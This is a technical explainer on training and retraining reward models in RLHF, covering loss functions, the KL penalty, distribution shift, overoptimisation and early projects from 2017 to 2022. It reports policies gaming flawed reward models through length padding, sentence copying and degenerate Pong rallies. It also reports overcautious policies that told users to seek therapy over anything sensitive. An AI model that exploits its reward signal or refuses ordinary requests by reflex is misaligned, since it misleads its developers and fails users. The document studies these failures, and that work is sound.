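# Training and retraining the reward model during RLHF

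## What the reward model does in RLHF and why it goes out of date

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model on people's judgements of its outputs. Developers use it where nobody can write a formula for a good result. Few people could define a helpful reply, for example, but most can say which of two replies they prefer. Researchers applied the method to Atari games and simulated robots in 2017 and to language models from 2019. It became widely known in late 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT and said it had trained the model with RLHF.

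Asking a person to judge every answer during training is usually infeasible, as *Reinforcement Learning in the Era of LLMs* (2023) points out, so developers collect a limited set of human judgements and train a second model, called the reward model, to predict them. The reward model takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, which stands in for human opinion during the rest of training. The language model that learns from these numbers is called the policy.

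The reward model is trained on answers that the policy, or some earlier version of it, wrote before reinforcement learning began. Reinforcement learning then changes how the policy writes, so the reward model has to score answers unlike any it was trained on.

### The training loop

The standard recipe comes from InstructGPT, an OpenAI model. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes it. About 40 contractors wrote example answers, and the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on roughly 13,000 prompts with such answers. The result is the SFT model (for supervised fine-tuning), which can already follow instructions to some extent.

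Labellers then ranked between four and nine answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of four answers yields six pairs of a preferred and a rejected answer, and a ranking of nine yields 36. The researchers trained the reward model on these pairs. They built it from a language model by replacing the last layer, which normally picks the next word, with one that outputs a score.

The last step used about 31,000 prompts and no human labels. The policy, which began as a copy of the SFT model, wrote an answer, and the reward model scored it. A reinforcement learning algorithm called PPO (proximal policy optimisation) then adjusted the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely. Ouyang and colleagues note that one can then collect new comparisons on the current best policy and use them to train a new reward model and then a new policy. In practice, most of their comparisons came from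 supervised models and only some from policies already trained with PPO.

### What the loss fixes and what it leaves open

The usual way to turn preference pairs into scores is the Bradley–Terry model, an old statistical model of paired comparisons. It gives the probability that a person prefers answer a to answer b, for prompt x, as

P(a over b) = σ(r(x,a) − r(x,b)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z).

The loss for one pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the choice the labeller actually made:

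loss = −log σ(score of preferred answer − score of rejected answer).

If the reward model gives the preferred answer 2.0 and the rejected one 0.5, the difference is 1.5, the predicted probability of the labeller's choice is 0.82, and the loss is 0.20. If the labeller had chosen the other answer, the loss would be 1.70, and training would move the two scores closer together and eventually reverse their order.

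The reward model's loss depends only on the difference between the scores of the two answers in each pair. Lambert (2026) notes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that adding one constant to every score leaves all the probabilities unchanged. The constant can even differ from prompt to prompt without changing the loss, because both answers in a pair respond to the same prompt. For example, two reward models trained on the same data might score a good and a bad answer differently, the first giving them 3.0 and 1.0 and the second −4.0 and −6.0. Both models predict that people choose the good answer 88 per cent of the time, and both have the same loss, even though the first model's score for the bad answer is five points above the second model's score for the good one.

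So raw scores from two reward models can't be compared directly, and a jump in average reward after a change of reward model may have nothing to do with quality. Centring the scores addresses this. Ouyang and colleagues shifted theirs so that the labellers' example answers averaged zero. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, set the initial policy's average score to zero for each model, and also rescaled the scores because two models can differ in spread as well as level. A single shift removes only the overall offset. Removing offsets that vary by prompt requires subtracting the average score of several answers to the same prompt.

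Reward models are usually judged by pairwise accuracy, the share of held-out preference pairs in which the model scores the preferred answer higher, regardless of how much higher. Ouyang and colleagues split their labellers into five groups and trained on four at a time. Accuracy was 72.4 per cent on labellers from the training groups and 69.6 per cent on those from the group left out. The labellers agreed with each other only 72.6 per cent of the time, so these figures are better than they look. A model could exceed that rate, because one that always predicted the majority view would match individual labellers more often than they match each other, but no reward model trained on data with this much disagreement will come near 100 per cent.

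### The KL penalty

If the policy chased the score alone, it could wander anywhere the score happened to be high. Developers therefore charge it for moving away from a reference model, normally the SFT model. The reward that the policy actually receives is

r(x,y) − β log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)).

Here π(y|x) is the probability that the policy gives to answer y, π_ref(y|x) is the probability under the reference model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The average of the logarithm over the policy's own answers is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models, so the penalty is called the KL penalty. According to Lambert, most RLHF implementations still used this penalty in 2026.

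Suppose β is 0.1 and an answer of 200 tokens (words or pieces of words) scores 2.0. If training has made each token 5 per cent more likely, the whole answer is about 17,000 times as likely as before. The natural logarithm of that is 9.8, so the penalty is 0.98 and the answer's reward falls to 1.02. A plainer answer that scores 1.5, and whose probability has not changed, has no penalty, so its reward stays at 1.5.

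The penalty limits how far the policy moves but does not correct the reward model, so small errors in the reward can still change the policy a lot. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) calculates that, at the theoretical optimum of the penalised objective, an error of Δr in the score difference between two answers multiplies their relative odds by exp(Δr/β). An error of 0.3 would turn an even preference into one of 57 to 43, which is hard to spot in noisy labels. With β at 0.1, the same error multiplies the odds of the favoured answer over the other by about 20. A real training run stops short of the optimum, and the size of the change depends on the optimiser and the model's capacity, but the policy still shifts towards the favoured answer.

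### Distribution shift, with an example

*Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) formally defines the reward model's error on an answer as its score minus the true reward. Training keeps that error small on average over answers from the reference policy, but afterwards the average that matters is over answers from the trained policy. This mismatch, called distribution shift, is the central difficulty. The reward model goes out of date in this way because the answers it scores change, even though its error on any particular answer stays the same.

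For example, suppose the labelled answers run from 50 to 200 words, and within that range the longer ones tend to be a little better because they leave less out. The reward model learns a small bonus of 0.5 points per 100 words. It then predicts that people will choose a 150-word answer over an otherwise equal 50-word answer 62 per cent of the time. If they do, the model is right on these data.

The policy is then trained against this reward model, which scores longer answers higher, so the policy's answers grow past 200 words. A 1,000-word answer scores 4 points more than a 200-word one, and the reward model predicts that 98 per cent of people would prefer it. Nobody has labelled such a pair, and most readers would probably find the long answer padded and choose the short one. The KL penalty does little to prevent this. With β at 0.1, a 4-point bonus favours multiplying the odds of the long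 answer by e^40, or about 10^17, which can turn something the SFT model would practically never have written into the normal reply. Pairwise accuracy doesn't reveal the problem either, because the held-out pairs come from the same short answers as the training pairs.

Gao and colleagues use length as a hypothetical example of this failure, and add in a footnote that they had seen it happen in other InstructGPT-style experiments, where policies wrote very long answers when people would have preferred short ones. To catch such cases during training, *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) recommends tracking the distribution of scores and inspecting answers with an unusually high reward but weak support from any independent check.

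The direct fix is to have people compare answers from the current policy. A few hundred comparisons between 200-word and 1,000-word answers would give the reward model evidence about when to stop rewarding extra length. The policy would then change in some other way, and the new reward model would eventually go out of date too.

### Overoptimisation and the gold reward model

Overoptimisation is the stage of training at which the reward model's score keeps rising while true quality falls. Lambert distinguishes it from overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples but badly on new examples of the same task. An overoptimised policy gets higher scores on new prompts too, but a high score no longer indicates a good answer.

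Observing this requires measuring true quality at many points in training, and collecting that many human labels is very expensive. Gao and colleagues instead used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold reward model, and treated its scores as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller proxy reward models, of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of those pairs. They optimised policies against the proxies and scored the policies' answers with the gold model during training. The proxy's score rose throughout, whereas the gold score rose and then fell, at a point that depended on the size of the proxy.

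Their analysis also helps show how much of the trouble comes from drift. Even without drift, true reward would rise less than the proxy's score. If the score is the true reward plus independent noise, selecting high scores partly selects answers whose noise happens to be high. When both quantities are normally distributed and the noise has a third of the true reward's variance, only three quarters of any gain in score is real on average. But true reward still rises with the score under this model, so it cannot produce a downturn. Gao and colleagues attribute the downturn mainly to answers that have left the reward model's training distribution, though this is their interpretation and they did not isolate the cause by experiment.

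They also varied the KL penalty. In their set-up, the penalty did not raise the gold score attainable at a given distance from the initial policy and had much the same effect as stopping the run early, though they warn that the result may be sensitive to training settings.

A gold model reproduces the mismatch between a proxy and its labels, but not any mismatch between the labels and what people actually want. Its labels can also be less noisy than human ones. Gao and colleagues always marked the answer with the higher gold score as preferred. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) used a reward model built on Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro as its simulated labeller and drew each choice at random according to the Bradley–Terry probability, so the lower-scoring answer was sometimes preferred when the scores were close.

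### Fresh answers are not fresh labels

In the basic RLHF loop, the policy writes new answers at every step and learns from the scores the old reward model gives them, including any errors in those scores. No person looks at these answers, so the reward model learns nothing new about what people prefer unless people are asked to label them.

The terms "online" and "offline" don't reliably show whether the reward model stays fixed during RLHF. *Towards a Unified View of Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (2024) observes that the terms have no agreed meaning. It classes RLHF with a fixed reward model as online, because the policy gets a score for each new answer at once, but notes that other researchers class the same procedure as offline. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (Xiong, Dong and colleagues, 2023) takes the second view and uses the term "offline PPO".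 *RLHF Workflow* (2024) bases the distinction on whether the developer can go back to the source of preferences during training.

Asghari and colleagues distinguish offline, periodic and online RLHF by when the labels are collected. The offline version collects all its labels on answers from the SFT model, fits the reward model once, and then trains the policy on new answers that the policy generates. The periodic version collects new labels at intervals, and the online version collects them with every batch.

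| Procedure | Answers the policy learns from | New labels for the reward model |
|---|---|---|
| PPO with a fixed reward model | Fresh, from the current policy | None |
| Rejection sampling fine-tuning (sample n answers, train on the one with the highest score) | Fresh, from the current policy | None |
| Periodic RLHF, as Asghari and colleagues ran it | Fresh, from the current policy | On answers from the latest finished policy, after every 25,600 comparisons |
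| Online RLHF, as Asghari and colleagues ran it | Fresh, from the current policy | On answers from the current policy, after every 64 prompts |

A similar ambiguity affects direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on preference pairs without fitting a separate reward model. Iterative versions sample new pairs of responses from the current policy, and either people or an existing reward model may choose the better response in each pair. If a fixed reward model chooses, the procedure is called online but still relies on old human judgements.

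### The choices a practitioner faces

The developer makes several decisions before training the policy. One is which model to start the reward model from, and how large it should be. Size affects both how well the reward model holds up when the policy is optimised against it and how much compute it needs to score each answer. The default loss is Bradley–Terry, which ignores how strongly a labeller preferred one answer, though some variants account for this. The developer can also train several reward models and combine their scores, after centring them, in the hope that the models will not all misjudge the same strange answer.

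The remaining decision is when to retrain the reward model and on what data. Meta repeatedly collected new human labels while building its Llama 2 chat models in 2023. A developer who does this must choose which model's answers to label, and whether to train the new reward model on only the latest labels or on all those collected so far. The periodic procedure of Asghari and colleagues uses all of them, and restarts both the reward model and the policy from their initial parameters each time. They report that more frequent refreshes give a better policy, but each refresh means training both models again, so available compute soon limits how often a developer can refresh.

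## Updating the reward model while the policy trains, 2017–2022

In the 2017 experiments on Atari games and simulated robots, researchers kept training the reward model throughout policy training. Researchers who applied the method to language models found continuous updates hard to run, and by 2020 they were collecting labels in large batches and retraining the reward model between batches. In 2022 Anthropic described an assistant it had updated about once a week. The early evidence that fresh labels help comes from a few comparisons in these projects, and those comparisons differ considerably in what they held constant.

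### Games and simulated robots

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained policies without giving them the game's score or the robot task's built-in reward. Three processes ran at the same time, without waiting for one another. The first ran the policy and used reinforcement learning to increase the reward predicted by the reward model. The second cut the policy's behaviour into clips of one to two seconds and sent pairs of clips to a person, who usually took three to five seconds to pick the better one. The third fitted the reward model to these choices, using the Bradley–Terry loss on the total predicted reward in each clip. The reward therefore kept changing while the policy was learning from it, so the researchers chose reinforcement learning algorithms that tolerate a changing reward. On the robot tasks, they also tuned a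 bonus for varied behaviour so that the policy would keep exploring.

"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" (2017) collected labels fastest at the start of training. In its Atari experiments, people first compared 500 pairs of clips from an untrained policy. The labelling rate then fell by half over the first 5 million frames of play, and to about a tenth by the end of the run at 50 million. The reward model had to be usable early but also adapt as the policy reached new parts of the game. To give new labels enough weight, the researchers trained it on only the latest 3,000, so a run with 5,500 labels had dropped almost half of them by the end. The language model projects that followed kept all their labels.

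The choice of which clips to label relied on an ensemble of three reward models, each trained on a different resample of the labels. The researchers drew ten times as many candidate pairs as they needed and kept those on which the three models disagreed most. This worked less well than they had hoped, and on some tasks it did worse than picking pairs at random. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, found that it brought no improvement over random choice and slowed the reward model's updates, so they dropped it. (Later work uses ensembles mainly to protect the policy from errors in the reward.)

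With 700 human comparisons per task, the policies of Christiano and colleagues nearly matched ones trained on the true reward in eight robot tasks. Atari was harder, and with 5,500 comparisons the policies learned a good deal on most of the seven games but never got past the first level of Q*bert. The researchers also used 900 comparisons, collected in under an hour, to train a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, for which nobody had written a reward function.

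In one ablation, the researchers collected all the labels at the beginning of training. The policies did poorly, and some behaved oddly. On Pong, the policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, which led to extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of shots. The researchers believed the reward model had captured only part of the true reward because the early clips did not represent what the policy did later. They concluded that human feedback has to be interleaved with reinforcement learning. Ibarz and colleagues likewise saw policies trained against frozen reward models collect predicted reward without doing the task.

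The ablation is cleaner than most later comparisons because its labels came from the true score, so they contained no human error, and each result averages three to five runs. But its distribution shift is extreme, since the early clips show an untrained policy acting more or less at random. A language model can already write when RLHF starts, so its first answers are a much better guide to its later ones.

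### Continuous labelling for language models

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) ran the comparison in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, using the 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2. The four tasks were continuing a story in a positive tone, continuing it with vivid physical description, summarising Reddit posts, and summarising news articles. Labellers chose the best of four outputs, so the loss extended Bradley–Terry from two options to four.

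In the offline condition, all the labels were on outputs of the original language model. In the online condition, labellers kept receiving outputs of the current policy, and the researchers trained the reward model once before reinforcement learning and 19 more times during it. Each time they started again from the original language model, with a new output layer, and made a single pass through every label collected so far. A schedule set the number of labels they needed before training episode n:

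l(n) = l(0) + (L − l(0)) × (1 − (1 − n/N)²)

Here L is the total number of labels, l(0) is the number collected before reinforcement learning starts, and N is the total number of episodes (2 million). Halfway through the episodes, labellers should have supplied three quarters of the labels due after reinforcement learning starts. Training paused if they fell behind.

People then compared the outputs of the two policies for each task.

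| Task | Labels per policy | Preferred online policy | Preferred offline policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive continuation | 5,000 | 50% | 50% |
| Descriptive continuation | 5,000 | 52% | 48% |
| Reddit summaries | 60,000 | 64% | 36% |
| News summaries | 60,000 | 65% | 35% |

The paper's introduction gives 71 per cent for the Reddit summaries, but its results table gives 64. Fresh labels made a sizeable difference to the summaries but no clear difference to style. Ziegler and colleagues suggest this may be because the style tasks need so little data. A pretrained model can already tell positive text from negative, so a few thousand labels on its own outputs are enough.

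The summarisation result is less secure than it looks, because human labels were too expensive for repeated runs. In the same tests, the Reddit policy trained on 60,000 labels won only 40 per cent of comparisons against one trained on 30,000. Doubling the labels is unlikely to do real harm, so gaps of that size can probably arise by chance, and the gap between the online and offline policies is only slightly larger. On ROUGE, an automatic measure of overlap with a human-written summary, the online policy led by about 3 points on news and 0.1 on Reddit. The researchers say that even the 3-point gap may be largely noise.

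The online policy also learned to mostly copy whole sentences from the source, which the researchers did not want. Labellers still preferred its summaries of Reddit posts to the human-written ones 96 per cent of the time. The researchers had instructed labellers to penalise inaccuracy but had not mentioned copying, and they suspect that some labellers checked for copied text as a quick way to confirm that a summary was accurate. Retraining on fresh labels could not correct the copying, because those labels favoured it too.

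Ziegler and colleagues partly blamed the online set-up for their failure to notice. Labels had to come back quickly, so by the time the labelling company identified a poor worker, some of that person's labels might already have been used to train the reward model. Labelling, reward model training and reinforcement learning also ran in one distributed system, so a bug in any part broke the whole run, and the researchers often had to switch to offline training to find it.

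One bug reversed the sign of both the reward and the KL penalty. The policy still wrote fluent English, but training now rewarded it for text that labellers would rate worst. Labellers had instructions to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, so the policy soon wrote only that. The researchers were asleep at the time and noticed the problem only after training had finished.

"Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences" (2019) proposed collecting labels in batches, as a compromise between collecting them all before policy training and collecting them continuously during it. The developer collects labels on the current policy's outputs, trains the reward model, freezes it while the policy trains, and then collects another batch on the new policy's outputs. Labels aren't needed in real time, so there is time to check them, and the reward model and policy can be debugged separately.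 The paper also cites a 2016 dialogue study by Jiwei Li and others, in which batched and online training performed similarly in simulation.

### Batches of summaries

The same group at OpenAI adopted batches for its next project, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020). The researchers alternated between sending large batches of Reddit summaries to labellers and retraining the reward model on all the labels collected so far. They called this the offline setting, although the reward model was trained on outputs from newer policies. They also trained the labellers closely, and on one subset of comparisons the labellers agreed with the researchers 77 per cent of the time, slightly more often than the researchers agreed with one another.

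The project went through four generations of reward model. The paper lists the sources of each one's labels, and the entries add up to roughly the following totals.

| Reward model | Labels in its training set | Labels on pairs that include a summary from a PPO-trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| First | 10,800 | 0 |
| Second | 41,900 | 0 |
| Third | 47,100 | 2,600 |
| Fourth | 64,700 | 14,700 |

Even the last reward model learned mostly from summaries produced by supervised models, humans, and best-of-n sampling, in which a model writes n summaries and the reward model picks one. Less than a quarter of its labels involved a policy trained by reinforcement learning.

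To test how far they could optimize a policy against the third reward model, the researchers weakened the KL penalty step by step and asked people to judge the summaries. The summaries improved at first and then got worse, until the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with human preference. The PPO summaries in that reward model's training data all came from one policy with a KL divergence of 1.8 from its SFT model, whereas the test reached 250. For the fourth reward model, labellers compared about 8,300 pairs of summaries from two policies at divergences of 9.4 and 19. The final policy of the same size had a divergence of 18, close to the maximum in those comparisons, though two policies can be equally far from the SFT model and still write differently.

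Stiennon and colleagues did not design their study to measure the effect of retraining. They had no systematic plan for which policies to sample and chose what seemed best at the time. Later reward models had more labels, but also cleaner data and better training settings. The published test of strong optimisation with PPO covers only the third reward model.

They did record two difficulties with labelling over a long period. First, labellers' standards may drift as they gain experience or as new people join. To detect this, most batches included comparisons between the supervised model's summaries and human-written ones, and the share preferring each stayed roughly constant. Second, outputs of a single trained policy are hard to tell apart. Researchers agreed with each other about 65 per cent of the time on pairs of these outputs sampled with a lot of randomness, against about 80 per cent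 when one summary came from the supervised model and the other from a person. Labels on the newest policy's outputs therefore tend to be noisier, even though those are the outputs on which the reward model most needs training.

### A weekly cycle at Anthropic

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes the most developed version of the loop from this period. Crowdworkers held open-ended conversations with models of up to 52 billion parameters. At each turn they saw two responses and picked the more helpful one or, when trying to provoke bad behaviour, the more harmful one. Anthropic calls its reward model a preference model.

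The data came in three parts. The base set had 44,000 helpfulness comparisons and 42,000 harmlessness comparisons, all between responses from a language model fine-tuned to behave as if its prompt contained many good example conversations. The second set added 52,000 helpfulness comparisons and 2,000 harmlessness comparisons, using the same kind of model with rejection sampling, where the reward model usually picked the best of 16 responses. The third set, which the researchers call online, had 22,000 helpfulness comparisons and no harmlessness comparisons. It came from policies trained with RLHF, which the researchers updated roughly weekly for about five weeks.

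Each round began with the best policy the researchers could train. Crowdworkers compared its responses, and the researchers mixed the new comparisons with all the old ones, then trained new reward models and then new policies. Because RLHF makes a policy's responses less varied, they gave the crowdworkers several policies at once, taken from different rounds and points in training.

Both models restarted from scratch each time, so "online" here differs from the 2017 method, in which one policy kept learning under a changing reward. Restarting discards any bad behavior the previous policy learned from errors in the old reward model, but it requires a full reinforcement learning run in every round. Bai and colleagues did not test continuing to train the same models.

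### High scores and the missing data

Bai and colleagues used this cycle because the reward model seemed least reliable at high scores. A reward model is calibrated if people choose the higher-scoring response as often as it predicts. On held-out comparisons, reward models trained only on helpfulness were very well calibrated, and those trained on both kinds of data were slightly underconfident. But when the researchers kept only the pairs in which both responses scored above a threshold, accuracy fell as they raised the threshold.

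They give three reasons for the lower accuracy: good responses are harder to tell apart, the training data contain few of them, and two high-scoring responses tend to have similar scores. Similar scores would lower the accuracy of even a perfectly calibrated model, because it should be unsure about close pairs, so the lower accuracy alone doesn't show that the high scores are wrong.

They had more direct evidence from a reinforcement learning experiment. They split the comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half, and trained a policy against one while scoring it with the other. The two models' scores agreed up to about 150,000 training samples. After that, the reward model used for training scored the policy higher than the other did, and the gap was smaller with larger reward models. The method can miss errors that both reward models share, since both halves came from the same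 crowdworkers and language models.

They also had crowdworkers compare versions of the final online policy saved at different points in training. The crowdworkers preferred the later versions, but by much less than the reward model's scores predicted. Much of the discrepancy arose because the policy wrote only one response during training, at the end of a conversation that other models had produced, but took part in the whole conversation in the test. Scoring the actual test conversations removed a significant part of the gap, but not all of it. This reward model had been trained on all three datasets, so the weekly cycle had not eliminated the overestimate.

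The cycle did supply more high-scoring responses, with the final reward model's scores rising from the base set to the rejection sampling set and again to the online set. This is partly circular, because the researchers had selected or trained the later models to score well with earlier reward models built from much of the same data. The final reward model's accuracy doesn't have this problem, because it was measured against crowdworkers' choices. The newer responses were harder for it to rank, even though it had trained on others like them. Its accuracy on held-out comparisons was 74 per cent for the base set, 70 per cent for the rejection sampling set and 67 per cent for the online set.

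Without such data, a policy could learn to overreact, as happened with harmlessness. Crowdworkers had picked the more harmful response at each turn, so the comparisons contained few examples of a sophisticated reply to a harmful request. Earlier in the project, many policies gave the same exaggerated reply to anything remotely sensitive, such as telling users to seek therapy whenever they expressed any displeasure. Their harmlessness scores had reached the extreme upper end of the range in the training data. The researchers partly fixed this by using more helpfulness prompts in reinforcement learning, and hoped to have crowdworkers choose the best response instead in future work.

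### The comparison with equal amounts of data

Crowdworkers clearly preferred the online policies to earlier ones trained on the first two sets alone. But the comparison was uneven, because the online run had about 20 per cent more data, a reward model that could process longer conversations, and better reinforcement learning settings. Bai and colleagues therefore ran a fairer comparison, on helpfulness only. They trained one reward model on the base set's 44,000 comparisons and another on a mixture of the same size, with about 15,000 from each of the three sets. They trained a 52-billion-parameter policy against each, with identical settings.

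Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy from the mixture. The paper plots the result as Elo scores, the ratings used in chess, and gives no overall win rate in the text.

This rules out the amount of data as the explanation, but only a third of the mixture was online data. Another third came from rejection sampling, which needs a reward model but no reinforcement learning, and the experiment can't determine which of the two helped more. The prompts also differed, because in both runs the researchers took some of the reinforcement learning prompts from the comparisons used to train the reward model. The second policy therefore trained on conversations in which the assistant's earlier turns came from better models, and these were probably closer to the conversations in the final test. The crowdworkers also changed during the project, and the researchers expect that their quality improved.

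### What remained unclear at the end of 2022

By 2022, several groups had concluded that a reward model needs labels on the outputs of recent policies, and that it is practical to collect these labels in batches. Bai and colleagues thought that repeating their cycle of collecting labels and retraining should keep improving both the reward model and the policy. Ouyang and colleagues, however, had already built a useful assistant, InstructGPT, with little of this retraining.

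It was still unknown how much of the benefit came from the labels being newer. In the summarisation project, each new reward model had more labels as well as newer ones. Anthropic's equal-sized comparison kept the number of labels fixed, but the prompts differed and the quality of the labellers may have too. The 2019 comparison of online and offline summarisation came closest to isolating the effect of newer labels in a language model, because both policies had 60,000 labels on texts from the same source. But it used a small model, labellers who rewarded copying, and one run per condition.

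None of these projects ran a clean test on a language model. Such a test would have labellers compare answers to the same prompts, with equal numbers from an old policy and a new one, and would repeat the training several times. The projects also did not test how often to retrain the reward model, or whether the policy should restart each time.

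## The reward model's starting point and size, from 2020

Developers build a reward model from an existing language model, so each time they train or retrain one, they have to choose which model to start from and how large it should be. Researchers have published a good deal of evidence on size but much less on the starting point.

### From language model to reward model

A language model converts the text it has processed so far into a long list of numbers called the hidden state. Its last layer turns that list into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and these scores determine the probabilities of the next token. Stiennon and colleagues gave their summarisation model a new last layer, called a scalar head, that outputs one number. The head multiplies each entry of the hidden state by a weight, initially random, and adds up the results. It computes the reward from the hidden state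 at the end of the answer, when the model has processed the prompt and the full answer.

The change removes little of what the model has learned. In a model with a hidden state of 4,096 numbers and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the old layer has about 205 million weights and the new one has 4,096. All the other layers, with billions of weights in a large model, start with their old values and adjust during training on preference pairs. The reward model has therefore already learned English, and needs the labels only to learn which differences between answers matter to labellers.

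Training is short because reward models overfit easily. Ouyang and colleagues made one pass through their data and found that further passes quickly reduced accuracy on new comparisons. Even a single pass overfit at first, when they shuffled the pairs from all the rankings together. A ranking could compare an answer with eight others, so the model trained on each answer up to eight separate times. They fixed this by processing all the pairs from one ranking in the same update. Gao and colleagues found that making four passes instead of one over 2,000 comparisons lowered the held-out loss only from 0.686 to 0.684, while one pass over 8,000 comparisons lowered it to 0.655. Random guessing gives a loss of 0.693.

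### Choosing the starting point

A developer can start the reward model from the pretrained model, the SFT model, the latest chat model, or a model already trained on other preference data. Ouyang and colleagues started the final InstructGPT reward model from a version of GPT-3 fine-tuned on public datasets, mostly question answering and reading comprehension. They did so largely for historical reasons, and say that starting from plain GPT-3 or the SFT model gave similar results. They give no figures, so the results may still have differed slightly.

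Bai and colleagues added a stage called preference model pretraining, in which the language model trains on other preference data before the crowdworkers' comparisons. In *Nemotron-Cascade*, Wang, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested a much larger version of this idea while building reasoning models at Nvidia. They trained reward models on 82,000 preference pairs, starting from several models in the open Qwen family, and measured their pairwise accuracy on RewardBench, a public test.

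| Starting model | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Instruct, 7B | 92.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Instruct, 14B | 93.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Instruct, 32B | 93.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Instruct, 72B | 95.2 |
| WorldPM, 72B | 94.1 |
| Qwen3, 14B, thinking mode | 46.4 |
| Qwen3, 14B, non-thinking mode | 91.7 |

WorldPM is a 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model further trained on about 15 million preference examples. Reward models that started from it did better early in training, but those that started from the ordinary chat model caught up and finished about a point ahead. The extra training may still help a developer with far fewer than 82,000 pairs, whose reward model would finish training before the early advantage disappears.

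The Qwen3 models have a thinking mode, in which they can write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. As reward models they did worse than the older chat model of the same size, and in thinking mode they scored below the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Wang and colleagues suspect that their preference data did not suit a model in thinking mode, and suggest that Qwen3's training concentrated on maths and code at the expense of general human preferences. Apart from that failure, the starting points of equal size differed by a point or two.

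### Knowing what the policy knows

One argument for starting from the latest chat model is that the reward model should have the same knowledge as the policy. Suppose the policy has learned the year of a treaty but the reward model hasn't. The reward model can't distinguish the right year from an invented one, so it gives the higher score to the more fluent or confident answer, and the policy learns to make things up. Meta started its Llama 2 reward models from chat model checkpoints partly for this reason.

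If the argument held strictly, the largest InstructGPT policy should have performed worse, because it had 175 billion parameters and must have stored many facts that its 6-billion-parameter reward model did not. Yet Ouyang and colleagues report that, in preliminary experiments, reward models of this size led to policies as strong as those trained with larger ones. The test may not have been very sensitive. They told labellers to put helpfulness above truthfulness in the training data, so a reward model could predict many of the labels without checking any facts.

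Making the reward model as large as the policy does not solve the problem either. Bai and colleagues tested a reward model with 52 billion parameters, the size of their main policy, on pairs of answers that differ in helpfulness, honesty or harmlessness. It got 86 per cent right. It was confidently wrong on three pairs, each time scoring a polished but misleading answer above an honest admission of ignorance. In the worst case, which concerned American presidential elections, the misleading answer gave the total number of electors as 270, which is the number a candidate needs to win.

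Anthropic's researchers had written that answer, so it was unlike the model-written answers in the training data. But the correct total (538) had very probably appeared many times in the training text of a language model that size. The loss only trains a reward model to predict which answer a labeller will choose, and a labeller who doesn't check the number may well choose the detailed answer. Stored knowledge therefore helps only if using it made the labels easier to predict during training.

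Wang and colleagues' final choice also went against the argument for a shared starting point. They trained their policies from Qwen3 base models but built the reward model from Qwen2.5 because it scored higher. The reward model had 72 billion parameters, so it probably contained more knowledge than the 8- and 14-billion-parameter policies anyway. None of these projects isolated the effect of a shared starting point, but later work found a penalty for building the two models on different bases.

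### Size and accuracy

To measure how size and data affect accuracy, Stiennon and colleagues trained seven reward models, with 160 million to 13 billion parameters, on between 8,000 and 64,000 comparisons of summaries. Doubling the model's size raised held-out accuracy by about 1.8 percentage points, and doubling the number of comparisons raised it by about 1.1. On these trends, a developer would need roughly three times as many comparisons to match the gain from doubling the model's size.

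The larger models also did better on unfamiliar text. On summaries of news articles, which were not in the training data, a reward model with 1.3 billion parameters agreed with labellers 62.4 per cent of the time and one with 6.7 billion agreed 66.5 per cent. Labellers agreed with each other 66.9 per cent of the time. The researchers also altered summaries by swapping the roles of the people in them. The smaller model scored the original above the altered version in 92.9 per cent of cases and the larger one in 97.2 per cent.

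But the larger model was still biased towards longer summaries. When an edit improved a summary by making it shorter, the 6.7-billion-parameter model scored the edited version higher only 62.6 per cent of the time, while people preferred it 76.4 per cent of the time.

Bai and colleagues found similar trends in conversations, using seven sizes from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. Accuracy rose by a roughly constant amount each time they multiplied the model's size. *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Sidahmed, Phatale and colleagues at Google, 2024) compared three sizes of PaLM 2 and found less regular results. Accuracy on Reddit summaries rose from 75.4 to 78.1 and then 78.7 per cent, so most of the gain came from the first increase in size. On harmlessness, the largest model was slightly less accurate than the middle one. On operating a phone's interface,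 accuracy kept rising, from 84.4 to 88.6 and then 93.1 per cent.

### Why InstructGPT used a small reward model

Ouyang and colleagues thought a reward model with 175 billion parameters could reach a lower validation loss than one with 6 billion. They still used a single 6-billion-parameter reward model for all their policies, which had 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters. Training was less stable at the largest size, and the smaller model trained well at a wide range of learning rates. Using one reward model also made the policies easier to compare.

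The instability mattered more because PPO also needs a value function, a model that predicts partway through an answer what reward the finished answer will get. Ouyang and colleagues started the value function as a copy of the reward model, so an unstable reward model would also have been a poor starting point for the value function.

Because the value function started as a copy of the reward model, a larger reward model also increased memory use twice over. During PPO, the largest run had to hold the policy and the reference model, at 175 billion parameters each, plus the reward model and the value function, at 6 billion each, for a total of 362 billion. If all four had been the size of the policy, the total would have been 700 billion, and the value function needs extra memory because it keeps learning during the run. Stiennon and colleagues, by contrast, used one size for the policy, reward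 model and value function. Reinforcement learning with their 6.7-billion-parameter models took about 320 GPU-days.

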